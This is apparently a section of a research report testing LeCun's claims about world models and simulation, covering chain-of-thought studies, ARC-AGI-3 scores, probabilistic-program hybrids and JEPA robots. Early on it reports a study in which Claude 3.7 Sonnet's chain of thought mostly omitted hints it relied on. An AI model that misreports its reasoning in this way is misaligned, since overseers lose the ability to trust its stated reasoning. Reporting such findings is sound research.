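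A standard transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it can do more computation on a hard question only by producing more tokens. This is one reason why reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. LeCun calls this method "very, very inefficient", a much weaker criticism than saying it can't work.

Only some chains of thought simulate the situation they describe. Suppose somebody puts a coin in a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table, then lifts the cup and puts it in the fridge. A model is simulating these events in words if it writes down where the coin is after each step and would answer differently if one of the steps changed. A model can also answer without simulating anything, by recognising a famous puzzle and repeating the usual answer. Claude seems to have done this when it treated Adu's flower, which was in plain view,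 as part of a standard false-belief task.

The text alone can't show which of these happened, because a model may reach its answer in one way and write down another. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The final answer usually changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others. In 2025 another Anthropic team added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of simulation when changing or shortening it changes the answer.

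In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) found an effect of this kind on a task that psychologists had thought required mental pictures. In one item, a person imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The researchers wrote 48 new items and added 12 from a 1989 study, then gave them to language models as text and to 100 people as recordings. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the final shape.

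| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 2.97 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 2.04 |

GPT-5 beat people when it reasoned at length and did much worse than them when it barely reasoned, as one would expect if it assembled the shape through reasoning. Letting o3 generate actual pictures as it reasoned lowered its score to 2.77, so a lack of pictures was not what limited it. The one participant who reported no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score among the 100 people, which also suggests that the task doesn't require pictures.

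The comparison with people is less secure. People could replay the recordings but were not allowed to draw, while the models had the instructions available throughout and could write down every intermediate shape. The researchers, who knew the intended answers, supplied half of each score. The paper reports o3's lead over people as significant, but its *p*-value of 0.0067 is above the paper's own corrected threshold of 0.0028. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both meet that threshold. Most of the other models did worse than people, including every open-weight model in the study, but those models are now old.

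### Photographs of block towers

Block towers let us compare language models with the noisy-physics account of human judgment. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of real towers to LLMs that can process images and asked whether each tower would stay up. The better models, such as GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, could usually describe the pictures but did little better than chance at judging stability. The researchers also asked causal questions, such as what would happen to a pile if somebody removed one block. No model matched people across the physical and causal tasks.

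The models might have failed because they could not simulate the towers, or because they could not see exactly where one block overlapped another. Giving a model the blocks' positions as numbers would help separate these explanations. In a follow-up study the same year, the team trained image models on towers and similar scenes. The models got better at the kind of task they had practised, but did not reliably improve on scenes that looked different or on other kinds of task. So the training probably taught them features of those pictures, and little general understanding of how blocks fall.

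These results were strong evidence for step 2 when they appeared, but the first study's models date from 2023 and early 2024. The later systems in the ARC-AGI-3 results are far better at working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. The tower studies show that a model can describe a scene fluently without being able to predict what will happen in it, but not whether this is still true of the best models in December 2026.

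### Games without rules or instructions

A player who must work out the rules of a completely new game cannot rely on remembered answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of such games, released in March 2026. Each uses a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. There are no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

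The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people. For each level, the human count is divided by the AI's count and the result is squared, with a small allowance for beating people. An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25% for that level. An AI that finished every level but took five times as many actions as people on each would get only 4% overall, so an AI with a low score may still have finished some levels.

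Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The human count for each level is roughly the median among people who completed that level. This leaves out anyone who got stuck, so an average person would score well below the human benchmark of 100%.

In March the best frontier model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Scores then rose very fast, as shown by ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September and the December results in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

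| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In April, these results fit LeCun's complaint that almost no AI agents could predict the outcomes of their actions, but by September they no longer did. With its provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games.

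The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes after each move. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long histories to fit the context window. OpenAI had introduced this harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used it to finish all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

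Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to this extra software. The harness accounts for the last 37 points, but it gives the model no information about the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only their notes would also play worse. Even without the extra memory, Astra scored about eight times as high as the best model in July.

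In early tests, a harness with hand-built strategies, which researchers had developed using a few of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Most of the understanding behind the higher score probably came from the people who wrote the harness.

### Building a model and searching it

How these systems play is direct evidence against the claim that they have no model to search. Astra invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make, in order. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

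Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made this procedure explicit. Their system, Schema, has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against every move so far, correct it, and then use it to plan. The program predicts the next state from a state and an imagined action, and the planner searches through the possibilities, which is what LeCun says reasoning requires. Schema scored about 99%, but this was on the public games, which are easier, and the team used a second model to replay games that went badly and kept the better result.

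The method doesn't depend on the largest models either. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports that an agent using an open model, run offline on a single graphics card, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The agent tested its ideas about the rules by trying short sequences of moves, and kept files of rules it had confirmed and ideas it had ruled out.

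One could argue that the program does the simulating and the LLM only writes it. This distinction matters for understanding what happens inside the network, but much less for step 2, because present machine learning includes agents with tools, and the LLM had to work out the rules before it could write them down. Astra also scored 62.7% under the standard harness, which gave it no way to run its own code.

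A more serious problem is how far the ability extends. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events. A small grid with exact rules also resembles code, where LeCun had already accepted that LLMs do well. Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, wrote on the day of the result that Astra builds them, and called it "extraordinarily" vindicating. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considers the robustness of the ability unknown and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

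Familiarity may also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for an earlier ARC test without being told it, which suggests that its training had included similar puzzles. Developers had just over five months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's result to practise on games of the same type. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so a model is unlikely to have memorised solutions, but it could still have learned general habits for exploring this sort of grid.

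LeCun's complaint about inefficiency also has some support. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it cost far more. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests hypothetical thinking outside games. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so training data can't contain the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting site, lets bots enter its contests and compares their forecasts with those of professional forecasters.

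People can forecast well without imagining the future. To judge whether a government will fall by Christmas, someone could imagine how a party revolt would unfold, or could count how often similar governments have fallen within three months and adjust for the latest news. Counting may well give the better answer, as with Bennett's librarian. So even if a bot forecast as well as skilled people, that would be only weak evidence that it was simulating possible futures.

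Conditional questions would reveal more. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that interest rates will rise, a 70% chance that house prices will fall if rates rise, and a 20% chance that prices will fall if they don't. It should then give a 40% chance that prices will fall overall (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). A system that gave 60% when asked directly would be answering each question separately, much as the taxi network gave good directions without a coherent map. Consistent answers would rule out that way of answering, but they would not prove that the system was simulating.

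As applied to simulation, step 2 is now false for the strongest systems in games with fixed rules, where they build a model, check it against experience and plan with it. It is still plausible for messy physical situations, where a system has to decide what to represent before it can predict anything and may have no easy way to check whether it was right.

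## Systems that reason with probabilistic programs

Tenenbaum and several colleagues build systems in which an LLM decides what might matter and writes it down as a probabilistic program. A separate, general inference procedure then runs the program to make predictions. Their prototypes answer questions about canoe races and toy blocks, and the researchers judge the prototypes mostly by how closely the answers match people's.

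### Growing up and scaling up

Tenenbaum calls the usual way of building AI "scaling up". It starts with a simple method of learning patterns, adds data and computing power, and relies on world models, reasoning and social understanding to emerge. The alternative, "growing up", starts with a small but complete decision-maker that has a model of the world, some goals and a set of possible actions. It chooses the actions whose expected rewards most outweigh their drawbacks. Experience and language then let it model more of the world, including other people. Tenenbaum argues in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI* that a human child is the only known system that reliably starts with less than full human intelligence and grows into it, so understanding how children do this would give engineers a roadmap.

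Tenenbaum expects scaling up to produce uneven abilities. One example is GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. This gap is strange by human standards, but it could come from what the developers chose to train on just as easily as from the lack of a built-in world model. A better argument for growing up rather than scaling up is that programs with built-in models of objects and agents can reproduce human judgments in detail, sometimes with no training on the task.

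### Working backwards from an action

Bayesian inverse planning infers what somebody wants and believes from what they do, by working out which wants and beliefs would have made the action sensible. This reverses planning, which goes from wants and beliefs to actions. An early version, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), inferred the goal of a figure moving around a simple scene. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the method to infer beliefs and desires together.

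Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested a fuller version with food trucks. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit a campus that has only two parking spaces, so at least one truck is always missing. A hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the nearer space, but he walks past it even though a building hides the other space.

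Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the student's favourite is equally likely to be Korean or Mexican. If it is Korean, he would walk past that truck with probability 0.1. If it is Mexican, he would do so with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(Mexican | walks past) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

But a student who prefers Mexican food has a reason to keep walking only if he thinks the Mexican truck may be round the corner, so the observer has to infer his preference and his belief together. The table shows this inference for four equally likely combinations of the two, using made-up probabilities.

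| Favourite | Expects the Mexican truck round the corner | Chance of walking past | Probability after he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Yes | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Korean | No | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Mexican | Yes | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Mexican | No | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A single action raises both the probability that he prefers Mexican food and the probability that he expects to find it to 0.82. In the experiment he goes round the building, finds the Lebanese truck and walks back to the Korean one. People explain this route by concluding that he likes Mexican best and Lebanese least, and that he wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene.

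The full model also includes what the student can see. Let *S* be the situation, *O* what he sees, *B*₀ and *B*₁ his beliefs before and after he sees it, *D* his desires and *A* his action. Then

Pr(*B*₀, *B*₁, *D*, *O*, *S* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *O*, *B*₀) × Pr(*O* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*).

From right to left, the factors are the observer's starting assumptions, what the student would see in that situation, how it would change his beliefs, and what he would then do. A planner supplies the last factor. It calculates the value of each action, allowing for the effort of walking, and gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × value), so the student usually but not always takes the best option. With β at 2.5, the setting that best fitted people's answers, he would choose the better of two options about 80% of the time if it were worth 0.55 units more than the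 other.

Sixteen adults rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people knew a person's preferences, saw only that person's route, and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
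|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes that people know the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only cues from movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue-based model predicted beliefs about as well as the full one, so the belief column alone doesn't show that people reason about causes. But the cue-based model needed ten weights fitted to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, while the full model used the same principles and one adjustable number in both. The 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fell into seven broad types and the model did not predict the small differences in people's desire ratings within a type.

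Baker and colleagues call the model a first approximation. It had to consider only 24 possible arrangements of the carts, and exact planning quickly becomes impractical as the number of possibilities grows. They also left out five scenarios in which the student's route was irrational, although people sometimes behave that way. And they didn't know whether the method could handle beliefs that people normally express in language, such as what Harold thinks Julie wants him to believe. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) takes a step towards this by using inverse planning to interpret sentences about what somebody believes.

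### Turning sentences into programs

Inverse planning needs a description of the situation in code, but people usually describe situations in words. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), by Lionel Wong and colleagues, proposes a three-stage method for connecting the two, called rational meaning construction.

1. Researchers write a probabilistic program that contains general knowledge of a subject, such as how blocks stack and fall.
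2. An LLM trained on code translates each sentence into the program's language. A statement becomes a condition that any imagined situation must meet, and a question becomes a query.
3. An inference procedure generates many possible situations, gives weight to those that fit the conditions, and answers the query from them.

The LLM translates the question but doesn't work out the answer, so Tenenbaum expects this method to work with much smaller LLMs than today's frontier models, using less data and energy.

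Cedegao Zhang, Wong and others tested the idea on tables covered with red and yellow blocks. Suppose tall stacks of red blocks stand near the middle of the table and a few short stacks stand at the edge, and fewer than half of the blocks in the short stacks are yellow. If somebody bumps the table, will more red or yellow blocks fall off? Most people would say red. The LLM turned descriptions like this into code for a physics simulation. Because "a tall stack" could mean many things, the researchers averaged the results over several translations and several simulations of each. According to Tenenbaum, the results predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier model had predicted judgments people made from pictures. Zhang's team also reported in their 2023 paper that the method matched people's judgments more closely than LLMs did alone with the same descriptions.

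Tenenbaum contrasts this success with the failure of image-reading LLMs to judge photographs of block towers, but the hybrid received a text description and a ready-made physics engine, while the LLMs had to find the blocks in a photograph and had no engine. The comparison with LLMs that read the same text is fairer, though it used models from 2023 or earlier and still gave only the hybrid an engine.

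### Writing a new model for each question

Rational meaning construction works only where somebody has already written the general knowledge into a program. Nobody can list in advance everything that might affect a canoe race, and a program that included it all would be too slow to run. Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggested that people avoid this problem by building a small temporary model for each question, containing only what seems relevant. Tenenbaum's group calls a system that does this a model synthesis architecture.

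In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a system that reasons with probabilistic programs, using Llama-3.1-70B, an open LLM from Meta. For example, the system might be told that Val and Gale lost the first canoe race to Sam and Kay, and asked to estimate how hard Sam tried.

1. **Translation.** The LLM writes one line of code for the result and another for the question. These lines use terms such as "lost" and "effort level" that no program has defined yet.
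2. **Background.** The LLM describes in English what might matter. For example, strength varies between athletes but stays the same all day, effort changes from race to race, and strong athletes tend to try harder. It also lists which of these depend on which. It makes eight attempts, scores them and keeps the best.
3. **Program.** The LLM turns the description into a working probabilistic program that defines the missing terms. The system uses the first program that runs.
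4. **Inference.** The program draws random strengths and efforts and works out who would win. The system discards every simulated tournament that contradicts a reported result, collects up to 1,000 that fit, and reads Sam's effort from those.

The last step lets the system account for new facts. Suppose Avery loses a tug-of-war match to Blake. In a toy program, each player is equally likely to be weak or strong, the stronger one wins, and a coin toss decides matches between equals. Avery loses about 500 of 1,000 simulated matches and is weak in about 375 of those, so the defeat raises the chance that Avery is weak from 50% to 75%.

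Now somebody mentions that Avery had a stomach virus. The LLM adds illness to the program, so a strong athlete with a virus pulls like a weak one, and a weak athlete with a virus loses to anybody healthy. In this version Avery loses about 875 of 1,000 matches and is weak in 500 of those. The chance that Avery is weak is now only 57%, because illness explains part of the defeat.

The LLM also supplies the numbers inside a real program. One program gave athletes a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in each match and cut their strength by 30% afterwards, while another had an energy drink raise strength by 30%. If these guesses are bad, the answer can be bad even when the inference is correct.

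### How closely the programs matched people

Wong and colleagues tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story had eight questions about the athletes and about future matches. In the first experiment, 78 people read descriptions that explained how strength and effort decide a match. In the second, 80 people read shorter descriptions and had to work this out themselves. In the third, 20 people read stories that included a new fact written by another participant, such as that somebody had barely slept. The researchers also gave the stories to Llama-3.1-70B alone, which answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

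The hybrid's answers generally matched people's about as closely as two random halves of the participants matched each other. Its lead over the LLM alone was largest when the stories contained new facts, and was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war. Psychologists had published tug-of-war problems like these for years, so Llama may have seen them in training, whereas the canoe races were new. For biathlon, the LLM alone matched people about as well as the hybrid did.

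The LLM alone seems to have given too much weight to surprising results. When a frequent winner lost one race, it sometimes rated the winner of that race as stronger, even though the other results suggested the opposite. A probabilistic program is less likely to make this error, because it can attribute one odd result to low effort and keep its estimate of who is strong.

The comparison favoured the hybrid in one respect, because its prompt for writing programs contained worked examples with complete models of similar stories, including the other sports. The LLM alone received only the story and the instructions given to people. Some of the hybrid's lead may have come from these examples rather than from running a program. The examples also limited the hybrid, which could rearrange their concepts but rarely invented new ones. It often mishandled facts about timing, such as a shoulder injury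 that affects later matches but not earlier ones, until the researchers gave it code for "before" and "after".

The test of new facts was also narrow. Wong and colleagues began with 81 comments and used nine, all about a single athlete, which excluded wider changes such as rain. People disagreed with each other a lot, so the measures of fit were imprecise. Wong and colleagues did not test a reasoning model. They expect such a model to do better alone but also to write better programs, so the gap could shrink or grow. The study also doesn't show that the hybrid's answers were right, because it measured their similarity to people's judgments.

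### AutoToM and newer language models

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answers were correct. The system applies inverse planning to questions about other minds without needing a researcher to write a model for each kind of question. An LLM extracts the events from the story, proposes the fewest mental states that might answer the question, and suggests possible values for each. The LLM then estimates separate probabilities, such as how likely someone with a certain belief and goal would be to take a certain action, and Bayes' rule combines them.

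AutoToM then decides whether its model is good enough by calculating

*U* = −*H* − α|*M*|,

where *H* is the uncertainty (entropy) of the answer, |*M*| is the number of mental states in the model and α is a small penalty for each one. If *U* is too low, the system adds another mental state or looks further back in the story.

In one story, Kavya, a florist, sees some fresh roses. A monkey nibbles them without her knowing, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM's first model included what she saw and believed but not what she did, and it gave a 50% chance that she thought the roses were fresh. The entropy was 0.693 and the penalty 0.04, so *U* was −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then added her goal and action. Somebody who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she thought were damaged, so the new model could infer that she believed they were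 fresh. With the first model, any answer at least about 64% certain would have met the threshold, so AutoToM can stop while its answer is still quite uncertain.

AutoToM used GPT-4o for every step that needed an LLM. Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM's accuracy with that of GPT-4o alone on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi (false beliefs) | 77.0% | 88.3% |
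| BigToM (everyday stories) | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA (long records of one person's actions) | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people interacting) | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% |

AutoToM gained least on short everyday stories and most on long sequences of actions, where an LLM alone has to keep track of many steps. When Zhang and colleagues specified the models by hand, the average rose only to 82.7%, so automatic modelling reduced accuracy only slightly. But researchers had supplied the kinds of mental state that AutoToM could choose from, which they took from earlier theories of decision-making. AutoToM sometimes suggested irrelevant possibilities, estimated probabilities badly or left out a mental state that mattered. Each question needed several calls to the LLM.

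GPT-4o is now a weak baseline. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a false-belief task that GPT-4o often got wrong. In the conference version of *AutoToM*, Zhang (2025) reports that the system also beat large reasoning models. Papernotes' summary of that version gives averages of 82.4% for AutoToM and 73.9% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025.

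Research on such hybrids has continued, but not with the strongest LLMs. *Who Knows What* (October 2026) tests a successor called PIP-ToM and reruns AutoToM with two newer open models of about 8 billion parameters each. It also points out that two earlier hybrids, BIP-ALM and LIMP, handle only beliefs and goals about where objects are in a home. These results suggest that explicit inference helps small or older LLMs, but they don't show whether it would help GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

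### Is this a departure from present machine learning?

In this report, present machine learning includes LLM agents that write and run code. A model synthesis architecture is an LLM that uses a probabilistic programming language as a tool, so these prototypes count. The Schema system did something similar on ARC-AGI-3 when it wrote each game's rules as a program and used them to plan, although it was designed to win games rather than to copy human thought.

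Tenenbaum disagrees with this view. Today's agents reason in language and may call on tools to make that reasoning more rational, which he thinks is backwards. In the hybrids, every answer has to come from the probabilistic model. GPT-4o's inferences and predictions about Jason and his fruit were often inconsistent. A probabilistic program that made both judgments would use the same assumptions for each, so it could not contradict itself in that way. But if the LLM writes a new program for the next question, the assumptions may change, and the answers may then be inconsistent.

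Developers could also get some of these benefits without a separate inference procedure. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such programs in training to teach the LLM to reason from examples to general conclusions. If that works well enough, developers might need the programs only during training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks already combine ideas and learn quickly in ways that researchers once took as evidence for symbols in the mind. On that view, probabilistic programs may describe the problems that minds solve, though minds and machines may not have to run them.

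LLMs are also reducing the need for hand-written models. Tenenbaum expects agents such as Claude Code to help researchers write Bayesian models in a day instead of weeks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used Gemini models to try to explain people's mistakes on ARC puzzles, where the solver must find the hidden rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The 93,855 attempts produced 8,246 different valid programs, each giving a rule that somebody might have followed to reach a wrong answer. These programs explain answers that people have already given, so they are tools for psychologists and not a new kind of AI system, but they show that LLMs can now write cognitive models in large numbers.

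A system that learned as a child does would be a bigger departure, and the language-based prototypes don't do this. Before Llama 3.1 wrote any models of canoe races, Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, far more language than any child hears. The model synthesis architecture also doesn't learn from the programs it writes or store useful concepts for later. Wong and colleagues leave both for future work. They also suggest that larger LLMs might invent new concepts more easily, which fits badly with Tenenbaum's hope of using much smaller ones. Tenenbaum accepts that the work is "still very preliminary" and that people wrote at least part of the code in every domain where the models predict human judgments well.

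A better example of growing up is EMPA, a game-playing system that Pedro Tsividis, Tenenbaum and colleagues described in 2021. It contains no LLM. It starts with general ideas about objects, agents and goals, writes a probabilistic program for each new game as it plays, and uses that program to test plans. It learned 90 simple video games about as quickly as people did. But it received each game as a list of objects and their positions rather than as an image, and its designers had chosen the kinds of rule it could consider. In 2021 no mainstream system learned new games as efficiently as EMPA. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so learning a new game quickly no longer requires a design like EMPA's. EMPA's remaining advantage is that it needed no human text.

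## Systems that learn a predictive model and plan with it

In systems that reason with probabilistic programs, a person or an LLM writes the model of the world as code. A neural network can instead learn its model from experience by predicting what will happen next. Researchers built agents of this kind well before LeCun started a company to develop them.

### MuZero and Dreamer

AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves using the rules of each game, which its programmers gave it. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, has to learn the rules. It played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, and learned 57 Atari video games from the screen. It chooses each move in a loop.

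1. One network turns the screen or board into a list of numbers, called the state.
2. Another network takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the reward (for example, points) that the action would bring.
3. A third network estimates how much reward would follow the last imagined state.
4. A search program repeats these predictions for many sequences of actions, and spends most of its effort on the promising ones.
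5. The agent takes the action that the search favours, observes what really happens, and starts again.

Suppose a game character stands at a fork and the agent controlling it looks two steps ahead. The agent gives each reward 90% of the weight of the one before, so the value of an action is *r*₁ + 0.9*r*₂ + 0.81*V*, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the predicted rewards for the two steps and *V* is the estimated value of all later rewards.

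| Action | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *V* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.95 |

The agent goes right, although going left gives a larger immediate reward. But if the screen shows a shut door on the right-hand path, and the model has learned that characters can't walk through shut doors, the imagined run stops at the door. The predicted total reward for going right falls to 0, so the agent goes left without having tried that door. This is mental simulation with a model the agent learned.

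Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains on sequences of events generated by its world model. Through this training, the agent learns which action to take in each state. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent trained this way no longer needs its world model after training. DreamerV3 was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, which takes a long series of steps such as gathering wood and making tools. A four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour using an earlier version.

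Machine learning therefore already uses simulation, but these agents depend on a reward signal and usually learn one environment at a time. MuZero also needed a lot of experience. In its main Atari experiment, it trained on 20 billion frames of each game, or about ten years of continuous play.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun spent more than ten years trying to get machines to learn how the world works by predicting video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains why this is harder than predicting text. The number of possible next words is limited, so a network can give each one a probability, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, is also unpredictable and unimportant.

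LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns each frame into a representation, a long list of numbers, and a predictor network predicts the representation of what comes next. Because the training error depends only on the representations, the encoder can leave out whatever the predictor can't predict. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without describing the position of every molecule.

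This freedom also creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder gave the same numbers for every frame, the predictor would always be right and neither network would have learned anything. Much JEPA research is about preventing this. LeWorldModel, for example, penalises the encoder unless its representations are spread out in a normal distribution. It has only 15 million parameters, and Maes and colleagues could train it on a single graphics card in a few hours.

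The best-known JEPA for robots comes from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the networks to predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, can predict the effects of a movement.

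To give the robot a task, somebody supplies a photograph of the finished result. The planner looks for the movements *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ that minimise

‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) − *z*‖₁,

where *P* is the predicted representation after those movements, *z* is the representation of the photograph, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. In the main experiments the planner looked one movement ahead. It tried 800 random movements, kept those with the best predicted results, and drew 800 new ones similar to them. After ten rounds the robot made the chosen movement, took a new picture and planned again. Replanning helps because the predictions are imprecise. In one test the right movement was 10 cm, and the model preferred about 5 cm in the same direction.

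Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. In the second lab, they compared it with Octo, which learned by copying demonstrations, and with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
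| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so they did part of the planning themselves. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Still, it is impressive that a robot could handle unfamiliar objects in a new lab after so little robot training.

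The amount of ordinary video used to train V-JEPA 2 is less impressive. It is more than 50 times the roughly 17,500 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, assuming 12 hours a day. LeCun argues that watching the world teaches a child more about it than all the internet's text teaches the largest chatbot (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), but prediction in representation space has not yet given machines a child's data efficiency.

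### Larger models and longer plans

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) reported a new encoder that raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points. In *RoboJEPA*, another Meta-led team (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) then used this encoder to study the effect of making the predictor larger. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on about 6,700 hours of activity by 12 kinds of robot.

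The best prediction error for a given amount of computing power followed a regular curve,

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(α − γ ln *C*),

where *C* is the number of computing operations used in training and *E* is the error that would remain however large *C* became. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it accurately predicted the errors of the two larger ones. In a simulated kitchen, abilities also appeared in a regular order. Moving the arm to a position took about 10²⁰ operations of training, getting round an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²², and pushing an object towards a target took about 10²².

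On a real robot arm, the largest model had to plan from only a photograph of the final result. It succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at pick-and-place. π0.5, a robot model that learned from human demonstrations and follows written instructions, succeeded in only 5% of attempts at grasping and 0% at lifting, but it did better than the planning model at pick-and-place, the hardest task, with 53%. The comparison is loose because the two models received their goals in different forms and π0.5's training data contains few demonstrations of lifting.

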